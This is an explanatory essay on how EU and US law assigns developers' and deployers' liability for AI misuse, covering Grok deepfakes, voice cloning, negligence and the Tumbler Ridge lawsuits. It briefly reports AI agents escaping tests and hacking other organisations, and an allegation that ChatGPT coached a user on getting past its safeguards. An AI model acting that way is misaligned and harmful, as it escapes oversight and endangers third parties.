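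The comparison is hard to make for weapons because researchers can't ethically let volunteers build them. In January 2024 OpenAI published an experiment in which 50 biology experts and 50 students worked through the stages of creating a biological threat. Some had only the internet, and others also had GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with it averaged 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. With groups of about 25, either the model added nothing or the experiment was too small to detect what it added. Results for GPT-4 are also weak evidence about later models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with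 basic technical training make biological weapons.

People also disagree about what to compare a model with when judging how much danger it adds. If every developer compares its new model with a competitor's latest release, each model can seem barely more dangerous than the last while the total danger grows. Comparing each model with the internet before chatbots avoids that problem, but it can lead a company to withhold help that everyone can already get from an open-weight model. The first comparison is more useful for deciding whether one company's refusal will prevent anything today, and the second for deciding how much danger the whole industry has created.

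An assessment of Grok that considered only what the model could do, and not how many people would use it that way, would have missed most of the harm from its sexualised deepfakes. Software for undressing people in photographs had existed for years, so such an assessment would have found little marginal risk. But Grok made the pictures easy to produce and posted them where the subject's acquaintances could see them. The New York Times reported that Grok's output over a few days exceeded whole collections of sexualised deepfakes from other websites.

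## What duties does the law already place on developers and deployers?

xAI could largely decide for itself how well to protect Grok before launch, because few laws prescribed safeguards for an image generator. The EU has since banned companies from supplying image generators that can easily undress people and lack adequate safeguards. Most other AI laws deal with possible catastrophes, with images that somebody has already posted, or with a list of sensitive uses such as hiring. A voice-cloning service still has few duties under them to the people whose voices its customers copy.

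### Listed uses under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on the "provider", which may be the company that trained a model or one that sells an AI system under its own name. The duties depend mainly on what the system is for. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it performs a safety function in certain regulated products or serves a listed purpose, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing. Voice cloning for audiobooks is not on the list, and a customer's secret plan to use such a system to fake a kidnapping does not make it high-risk.

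Under Article 25, a firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or adapts another system to a use listed as high-risk. An employment agency that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants, for example, takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider must then give the agency documentation, explain how the system is known to fail, and provide access for testing. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), however, the original provider has none of these duties if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A developer may therefore be able to avoid them with one sentence in its terms, leaving the agency responsible for a model it cannot examine.

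*Article 26*, published by the European Commission, requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and report serious incidents. If they have reason to think the system may be dangerous when used as instructed, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the regulator. That duty suits a faulty product better than a customer who ignores the instructions. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. The bank in the Nottingham cash-machine case kept its authentication data for about that long, and the data was gone by the trial.

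None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Its preamble explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The Act already places one duty on the invented voice service, which must mark its output as artificial in a form that software can read. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the duty began in August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on sale, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not require the service to ask whether the daughter agreed to the clone, although data-protection law may.

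The 2026 amendments also weakened the duty to teach "AI literacy". Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they must take measures to "support the development" of that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Legislators wanted to spare smaller firms the expense. The change makes little difference to targets of misuse, because the duty only ever covered staff and others who operate a system on the company's behalf, not members of the public who might be deceived by a cloned voice.

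### Misuse of the most capable models

The Act places its clearest duty to anticipate what users will do on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, requires these developers to test their models by attacking them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models from theft. Their assessment must cover risks from a model's use as well as its development, so they can't leave out misuse on the ground that somebody else commits it.

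A risk is systemic only if it comes from the model's advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. Fraud against millions of people might qualify, but one fake kidnapping would not.

Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that Article 55 covers. A company that signs the chapter must write a framework stating how much risk it will accept and what it will do when a model approaches that level. It must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over the model. It must also look for other risks, but everyday fraud and sexual images of classmates are not on the compulsory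 list. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

### The Commission's first cases

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, get access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It first used these powers that month, when it asked leading developers about security and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

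OpenAI and Anthropic then received requests about AI agents that had escaped from tests during the summer and hacked other organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to Bloomberg's sources, quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

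The first real test of the Act is not a misuse case, because nobody asked those agents to attack anyone. The Act may not even apply, since it exempts research and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers tests that go wrong. The requests are still relevant to misuse. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said they also covered how developers monitor the use of their models. A developer that ignored signs of fraud among its customers would have trouble answering questions about its monitoring.

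The AI Office also supervises AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms. Grok fits both categories. For a system built into a platform, the Commission is supposed to start from the platform's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. Vergnolle found that X's assessments had left Grok out. A national authority would instead supervise a small voice service that buys its model from another company, so the AI Office might examine the model while the national authority examined the service.

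The office may also be understaffed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which considered the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### Tools that undress people

The new EU ban took effect on 2 December 2026, too recently for anyone to know how well it works. It prohibits companies from supplying an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. A company that breaks either ban can be fined €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

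The law plainly covers an app whose purpose is to undress people. The supplier of a general image generator breaks the law if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from the system without significant technical changes, and if the supplier lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this and to correct reported misuse. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. They must also withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them.

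X Corp. and xAI told the Canadian privacy office that users bore primary responsibility for what they generated. That would be no defence to this ban, because the safeguards have to prevent foreseeable misuse by users.

The ban has limits, however. It does not cover realistic pictures of partly naked people if no intimate parts are visible. Many of Grok's pictures showed women in bikinis, and a company could go on making most of those without breaking the ban. The ban on using such systems applies only to deployers who use them for the forbidden purpose. The Act doesn't count people acting privately as deployers, so a pupil who uses AI to make a fake nude of a classmate falls under national criminal law instead. The classmate can complain to a regulator and keeps her rights under national law, but the amendments give her no new claim for compensation.

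In January 2026, during the Grok affair, the British government announced that it would use its Crime and Policing Bill to criminalise supplying tools designed to create intimate images without consent. Such an offence is easy to apply to an app that advertises undressing, but Grok was designed to do many things, and its makers could argue that this was not one of them. The EU's test avoids that argument because it depends on what people can foreseeably get the system to produce. A criminal court also has to be sure of guilt, and the seller of an undressing app may be abroad. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 had already made it an offence in England and Wales to create an intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one.

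The American Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, deals mainly with what happens after an intimate image has been made. It makes publishing such an image without the consent of the person shown a federal crime, including when AI made the image. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces this duty, and the victim cannot sue the platform under the Act for failing to meet it.

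For a girl at a school like Westfield, a 48-hour removal deadline is much better than pleading with an unresponsive platform. But her classmates can save the picture within minutes, and she has to find it before she can report it. The removal duty doesn't cover an image generator that delivers pictures only to the person who requested them. Critics also fear that platforms will delete lawful pictures in response to false requests, because checking takes time and the Act protects platforms that remove material in good faith.

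### California's and New York's disclosure laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must publish a report with each new frontier model that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

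The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Employees who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger can sue, but people harmed through misuse of the model cannot sue under the act.

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An incident would have to cause 100,000 losses the size of the father's to reach the second figure. The definition also covers only certain kinds of conduct. Expert help with a biological weapon counts regardless of who asks for it, but cyberattacks, theft and extortion count only if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. If an extortionist closely directed a model's attack on hospitals, the attack might therefore fall outside the definition, even though it is clearly misuse.

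New York's RAISE Act is similar. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments replaced much of the text with provisions modelled on California's. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Victims cannot sue under this act either.

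These penalties are small for the companies concerned. A million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest developer that counts as large, and the EU can fine the same company at least fifteen times as much. Bad publicity may worry such a company more than the fine. A disclosure law can reasonably rely on that, but its effect then depends on whether customers and investors care about what they read.

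### A federal duty of care

In the autumn of 2026, American senators discussed going further. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that their draft would create a "duty of care" requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

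SB 53 requires a Californian developer to do what its own framework promises, so the developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Under a duty of care, a regulator or court could find the framework itself inadequate. The duty's effect would depend largely on who decides what is reasonable, and the negotiators had not settled who would run the safety tests. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that they had published no text as of mid-September.

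Anthropic circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. That month, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the outside evaluators who test models would not need a licence. As a developer, Anthropic has an interest in how such a law is written, but it was also asking for more regulation than it then faced. Neither its bill nor the senators' draft has become law.

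Both drafts would override some state laws. One of Rozen's sources said the senators' draft would override, for example, laws about people using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons, which are the main focus of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Developers would prefer one set of rules to fifty, and a national government is better placed to judge secret evidence about weapons. But Congress has been slow to pass AI laws, and an override combined with a weak federal duty could leave Americans with less protection than they have now. A clause that overrides only state safety rules leaves victims free to sue under ordinary state law, whereas a broad one might stop them. Anthropic conceded that its own clause was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

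### Harms between the laws

The table compares the laws that legislators have passed, together with the British offence as the government announced it.

| Law | Party bound | Act required | Enforcer | Remedy for victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 (from December 2027) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Follow instructions, monitor, keep logs, report serious incidents | Mostly national authorities | Complaint to the authority |
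| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable models | Test, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | AI Office | None of its own |
| AI Act, intimate-image ban | Suppliers of AI systems, and deployers who use them to make such images | Have adequate safeguards, or don't supply the system | AI Office or national authorities | Complaint; existing national claims |
| SB 53 | Mainly large frontier developers | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | California's attorney general | None of its own |
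| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | New York's attorney general | None of its own |
| Take It Down Act | Platforms that host users' posts | Remove the image within 48 hours of a request | FTC | Removal of the image |
| British tool offence | Suppliers of tools designed for intimate-image abuse | Don't supply them | Police and prosecutors | None of its own |

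None of these laws makes a developer or deployer pay the person who was harmed. That is normal for preventive duties, but it means the father gets nothing even if a regulator fines the voice service. To be compensated, he would need a rule about liability or reimbursement.

Most of them would not have protected him beforehand either. His loss is far too small for SB 53 or Article 55, the voice service is not high-risk, and the caller used it to clone a voice, not to make a sexual image. The EU's test for image generators could in principle apply to voice cloning. Unauthorised clones are foreseeable, anyone can make them repeatedly without modifying the service, and requiring a recorded statement of consent is a reasonable safeguard that at least one company already uses. Legislators have not applied the test to voices. They acted on intimate images because a scandal made the harm visible.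 The harm from voice scams is less visible because victims lose their money one at a time and seldom learn which service made the clone.

The two state laws exempt small developers through thresholds for revenue or computing power. The exemption makes sense for catastrophic risks, since for now only rich companies can train the most capable models, and a two-person start-up can't staff a safety department. It makes less sense for fraud, because a modest model can clone a voice, and the voice services that relied on a ticked box for consent in the Consumer Reports test were far smaller than Google. A duty that costs little, such as checking consent, need not depend on a company's size.

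Altered open-weight models are the most difficult case. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, a developer that releases a sufficiently capable model for anyone to download must first assess what people might do with it. But someone who retrains that model to stop refusing requests and posts the new version online normally has no duties under Article 55. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a person who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

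The intimate-image ban works somewhat better, because it applies to anyone who supplies a system for making such images, regardless of computing power. Whether it covers the original developer depends partly on whether making the images takes "significant technical modification", which the regulation does not define. If a short retraining run counts as significant, a developer can release an image generator even if a hobbyist could remove its safeguards in an afternoon. If it doesn't, few developers could release an image generator without risking a breach. The preamble allows some middle ground, because regulators may consider how a company releases its system when they decide which corrections are reasonable. Whichever reading the courts adopt, they will still need to find the person who altered the model, who may be as hard to trace as the caller.

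### Does disclosure prevent anything?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require documentation from companies. One objection is that a developer can describe a risk in detail and go on creating it. Securities law offers some evidence for this. Allmendinger and colleagues found that American companies' filings had covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, which embarrass the company, but in only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to elections or public information. Companies revised their risk disclosures to reflect a specific incident only about 1% of the time. The researchers also cite work showing that companies' cybersecurity warnings became less predictive of later breaches after the regulator issued guidance in 2011 and companies started to warn of cyber risks whether or not they were particularly exposed.

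The same researchers cite two cases in which publicity did seem to reduce harm. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to report their safety records in financial filings, and AI companies narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates between groups of people after an independent audit published them. Breach-notification laws may also have cut identity-theft complaints by about 6%. These disclosures all contained specific facts that the company could not easily obscure, such as a count of injuries, a measured error rate or a named breach, whereas a safety framework is mostly a company's own statement of its intentions.

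SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The attorney general can enforce this duty only if a framework's commitments are specific enough to break. A promise to review flagged accounts within a day could be checked against the company's records, but a promise to "monitor for misuse where appropriate" would be very hard to enforce. The act lists topics the framework must cover but lets the company decide how specific its commitments are.

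Incident reports are more factual than frameworks, but the public sees few of them. California's emergency office keeps individual reports confidential and is to publish anonymised summaries from 2027. Under the EU's Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to regulators, but not to the public. There are good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed report could teach other offenders how to defeat a safeguard. But secrecy also prevents customers and victims from putting pressure on the company, so any improvement depends on the regulator reading the reports and having the power to act on them. The AI Office can order a developer to reduce a risk that a report reveals. California's emergency office can only receive the report, though the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company sent it late, failed to send it or lied in it.

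## When must a developer pay for what a user did?

The father in the invented kidnapping would have to sue the voice service to recover his $10,000 from it, and in the United States he would probably sue for negligence. Other people are already suing AI companies over harms involving chatbot users, including suicides and mass shootings. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) counted more than 30 such suits by September 2026, most of them about OpenAI's ChatGPT.

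### What the father would have to prove

A negligence claim has four elements: the defendant owed the claimant a duty to take reasonable care, the defendant breached that duty, the breach caused an injury, and the injury is of a kind that courts compensate.

Whether the service owed a duty depends a good deal on how the father describes what went wrong. Under American law, people generally owe strangers a duty not to create unreasonable risks of physical harm through their own conduct, but no general duty to protect them from other people. So the father should argue that the service cloned his daughter's voice for an impostor, not that it failed to warn him about the caller.

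To show a breach, he could point out that the service accepted a ticked box when Descript was already asking for a recorded statement of consent. A jury would decide whether a reasonable company would have done more.

To establish causation, the father must first show that the fraud would not have happened without the breach. The company might answer that the caller would have gone to a competitor that also accepted a ticked box, though a court may have little sympathy for a careless company that defends itself by pointing to careless rivals. The father must also show that the breach and the loss are closely enough connected for the company to be liable, and the caller's crime makes this harder to show.

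Even if he overcomes that, his claim may fail on damage because he lost only money. He would have a better case if the call had caused a physical injury, such as a heart attack. American courts seldom award negligence damages for purely financial losses between strangers, because one careless act could then lead to unlimited claims.

### When a crime breaks the chain

A court may treat a deliberate crime as a superseding cause, which relieves whoever was careless earlier of liability. But if the risk of such a crime is what made the earlier conduct careless, the crime doesn't excuse it. The American Law Institute, a body of judges and scholars, has long stated the rule this way, and courts often follow its summaries of the common law. Without this exception, someone who neglected a duty to guard against burglars would escape liability whenever a burglar came.

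A federal appeals court relied on this reasoning in *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970). A landlord in Washington knew that criminals were attacking tenants in his building's shared hallways but had let security lapse. After an intruder attacked another tenant, the court held the landlord liable.

*Remsburg v. Docusearch* is closer to AI misuse. In 1999 a man bought a woman's Social Security number and work address from Docusearch, an online information broker, then went to her workplace and killed her. She had never dealt with the company. In 2003 the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that a broker has a duty to take reasonable care towards the person whose details it sells, because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable risks of the sale. People normally have no duty to protect others from crime, but the court made an exception for conduct that creates "an especial temptation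 and opportunity for criminal misconduct".

Courts have been less willing to hold manufacturers liable. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed no duty to people whom criminals shot with illegally obtained guns. The court reasoned that the makers were too remote from the shootings and that the class of possible claimants was too large.

The voice service resembles Docusearch more than Beretta. It dealt directly with the offender, did a specific job for him and could have refused. Consent checks are meant to stop people from cloning voices without permission, so the offender's crime does little to excuse the service for skipping one. The developer of the underlying model is further removed from the crime. If it released the model's weights publicly, it may never have heard of the service or the caller.

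A claimant has to show that the misuse was foreseeable and also identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Foreseeability alone isn't enough, because any developer of a popular model can foresee that somebody will misuse it, just as anyone who sells telephones can.

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Legal scholars have mostly favoured alternatives to negligence for AI. In his 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence for foundation models, which developers train on broad data and customers use for many purposes. The alternatives he considers are strict liability, product liability, and vicarious liability, under which a developer would be liable for its model much as an employer is liable for an employee.

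Ramakrishnan's argument rests largely on benefits that the developer doesn't receive. A model that finds software flaws helps thousands of companies repair their systems, and most of the value goes to them and their customers. It also helps some thieves. If the developer had to pay for every theft but could charge for only part of the benefit, it might withhold a model that does more good than harm. Under negligence, a court can consider these wider benefits when deciding whether the developer acted reasonably. Ramakrishnan also thinks negligence is flexible enough to adapt to a technology that may act as a speaker, a tool or an agent.

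He would change the law in two ways. First, courts should award damages for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. This might solve the father's problem of having lost only money, but that depends on which human the model is compared to. A person who rang him pretending to be his kidnapped daughter would be committing fraud. But a voice model that reads out a script is also a bit like an actress who innocently records the same lines, believing they are for a film.

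The other change is a malfunction doctrine, which American courts already use for products. If a new car's brakes fail for no apparent reason, the driver may not have to identify the defect. Ramakrishnan would let a claimant go before a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model did something closely resembling an intentional tort or crime, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety. This would help a company attacked by a runaway agent more than the father, because the voice service produced what its customer ordered and so did not malfunction.

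### Is a chatbot a defective product?

Many claimants now argue both that the company was careless and that its product was defective. An American design-defect claim typically depends on whether a feasible safer design would have prevented a foreseeable harm. In a strict-liability state, the claimant does not have to prove fault, but asking whether the company should have chosen a safer design is close to asking whether it took reasonable care.

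Product liability developed around physical goods, and courts have often refused to apply it to ideas and words. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the claims go forward. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She found the claims legally plausible but did not decide whether the mother had proved them. The mother's lawyers celebrated the ruling in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025). Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide the case.

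The boy had no wrongful purpose, so *Garcia* is not a misuse case. Plaintiffs are now using the same theories in cases where a user killed somebody else. Courthouse News reports on a federal suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. His estate and hers have both sued OpenAI for defective design and failure to warn. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause the case because of the parallel one in state court. The judge refused, saying the company had repeatedly misstated the law, but he did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective. Another suit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT gave a woman in North Carolina a "personalized plan" for murdering her husband.

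### Does Section 230 protect AI output?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives online services immunity for content that someone else provides. If a user posts a libel on a social platform, the victim can sue the user but generally not the platform. The immunity doesn't cover content that the service is "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing.

ChatGPT composes its answers, so it is hard to describe them as someone else's content. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, and the two original sponsors of Section 230 have said they did not mean it to cover generative AI. A company can still argue that its model merely processes what the user typed and what other people wrote in the training data. That argument works best when the system quotes or summarises a web page, and is weak when a user supplies one sentence and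 the model writes a detailed plan.

The kidnapping case is less clear. The caller wrote the script, so a court might treat the words as his. But they frightened the father because he heard them in his daughter's voice, which the service produced. When a user on X has Grok undress a classmate, the user provides a photograph and an instruction, and Grok generates the fake nude body. Section 230 would more plausibly protect X for hosting the finished picture than xAI for making it.

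A claimant can also sue over a product's design instead of its content. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged young drivers to race. A federal appeals court refused Snap immunity because the complaint was about how the company had designed the filter, not about anything a user had posted.

AI companies have often relied on the First Amendment instead. When Character.AI asked Conway to dismiss the case, it argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech and did not raise Section 230. She declined to accept that argument at such an early stage. Even speech in a book can sometimes create liability. In 1997 a federal appeals court allowed the families of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended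 to help criminals. An AI developer would not concede that. But unlike a book, which gives every reader the same instructions, a chatbot may be answering someone who has just described what she wants to do.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

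OpenAI wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that its automated system had detected the shooter's account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. The company closed the account but did not report her, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. It also disclosed that she had opened a second account after the ban, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

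Families and survivors sued OpenAI, first in British Columbia and then in California, where the company has its headquarters. CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI* describes an early claim, in which the mother of a badly wounded 12-year-old alleged that the company had specific knowledge of long-range planning for a mass killing. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reported a total of 37 claims after witnesses joined in September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that the province's premier blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation. British Columbia then filed its own suit, and by November the total was 41.

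| Question | What OpenAI has said | What others allege or report |
|---|---|---|
| What did the reviewers think? | The account did not meet the threshold for telling the police | Plaintiffs allege that two employees saw a credible threat and recommended contacting Canadian authorities |
| Who decided not to call? | The company did, after human review | British Columbia alleges that managers rejected their own reviewers' advice |
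| Did the ban work? | No, she opened another account | British Columbia alleges that the company's protections were inadequate and unenforced |
| What did ChatGPT tell her? | It refused many requests and urged her to get help | *Mother Jones* reported that it praised an ammunition device she had made and told her how to word requests to get past its safeguards |

McIntyre (2026) reports the allegations about the reviewers in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, and Weichel (2026) reports the province's allegations in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. No court has tested these allegations.

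OpenAI first tried to move the dispute to Canada. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) describes dozens of motions the company filed in September. OpenAI argued that the shooting involved British Columbia's police, schools, gun rules and mental-health services, and that most of the evidence was there. The plaintiffs answered that most of the people who reviewed the account were in California. They also had a financial reason to stay in U.S. court, since British Columbia's wrongful-death law could leave some families with very little.

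In November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits on other grounds. According to McIntyre, the company argued that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations as it protects books and video games, and that neither OpenAI nor Altman had a duty to warn the police.

The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, had not ruled on those arguments by 5 December. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that in her latest decision, on 3 December, she ordered the release of most of the chat logs, except advice on weapons and explosives, because OpenAI had not given compelling reasons to seal them. She wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. OpenAI had refused British Columbia's request for these records, so the public debate had relied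 largely on leaks.

### Did OpenAI have to call the police?

The plaintiffs can argue either that OpenAI helped the shooter or that it failed to stop her. If ChatGPT gave her useful advice on weapons, they can argue that the company's product increased the danger, so the ordinary duty of care applies. If they complain only that OpenAI didn't call the police, they need an exception to the rule that people do not have to protect strangers.

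One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, relies on an exception for therapists. In *Tarasoff* (1976), a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The plaintiff argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

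The company's lack of a licence is a rather formal objection to applying *Tarasoff*, because the court was concerned with the therapist's relationship to the patient and what he knew. A stronger objection is that a therapist has met the patient and is professionally trained to judge threats, while a company reviewing flagged accounts sees text from strangers, many of whom are writing fiction or exaggerating. California has also narrowed the therapist's duty by statute to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim, so even a licensed therapist might not have had to warn anyone if the shooter described violence without naming a person or place.

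OpenAI used the same defence in Florida, where it told a court that it could not have known what the gunman at Florida State University was planning in April 2025 and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It is harder for the company to claim ignorance in the Tumbler Ridge case, because its employees had read the account.

Causation will also be difficult to prove. The province states in its complaint that "One telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police, could have prevented the killings. It is easier to accept that a call could have prevented them than that it would have. The plaintiffs must show what officers would probably have done with a report in June 2025, and whether that would still have mattered the following February.

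OpenAI also disputes how much ChatGPT contributed. According to the company's motion, as reported in the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. After an update in the autumn of 2025, she complained about the new model, wrote that she would switch to another AI tool, and cut her use by over 90%. This helps OpenAI if ChatGPT gave her little that she used in the attack. But what ChatGPT said when it didn't refuse matters more than the number of refusals, and the requests it refused were also warning signs.

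OpenAI has since changed its policy and says it would report the same account today. Global News reports that the company had made its threshold "more flexible" several months before its February letter, which was probably before the shooting. American courts usually don't let a plaintiff use improvements made after an accident to prove earlier negligence, but that rule might not cover a change made before the accident. The plaintiffs could ask why the company didn't look again at accounts it had banned under the old threshold.

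### Should knowing more mean owing more?

If OpenAI had never examined the account, the claim that it should have called the police would be much weaker, so another company might conclude that it's safer not to examine accounts.

American courts have faced this problem with online services. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's libel, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. An earlier decision had protected CompuServe, which did not review what users wrote. Congress passed Section 230 largely so that services could moderate without becoming liable for what they missed.

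Ramakrishnan similarly expects the threat of liability to discourage AI developers from investigating new risks and disclosing what they find, although society depends on them to do both. British banks reacted in much the same way when they could only lose money by investigating a cash-machine complaint. Ramakrishnan thinks courts can't fully fix this problem in AI by adjusting liability rules, and he wants regulation that lets government bodies or neutral experts check the developers' work.

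Courts can reduce the problem by asking what a reasonable company would have known, so that a developer doesn't escape liability by choosing not to look. But a jury would then have to decide how much private conversation a reasonable company reads. Another possibility is to have separate rules for searching and reporting. American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find, but not to search for it, and gives them some protection from suits over their reports. This makes reporting less risky, but services still have a reason not to search, because they must report what they find.

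No comparable rule specified when OpenAI had to report a planned shooting. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-policy clinic, points out that restricting young people's access to chatbots would also leave unsettled what a company must do when its system detects alarming behaviour. Until legislators decide, each company sets its own threshold for reporting, and a jury may later find that threshold unreasonable.

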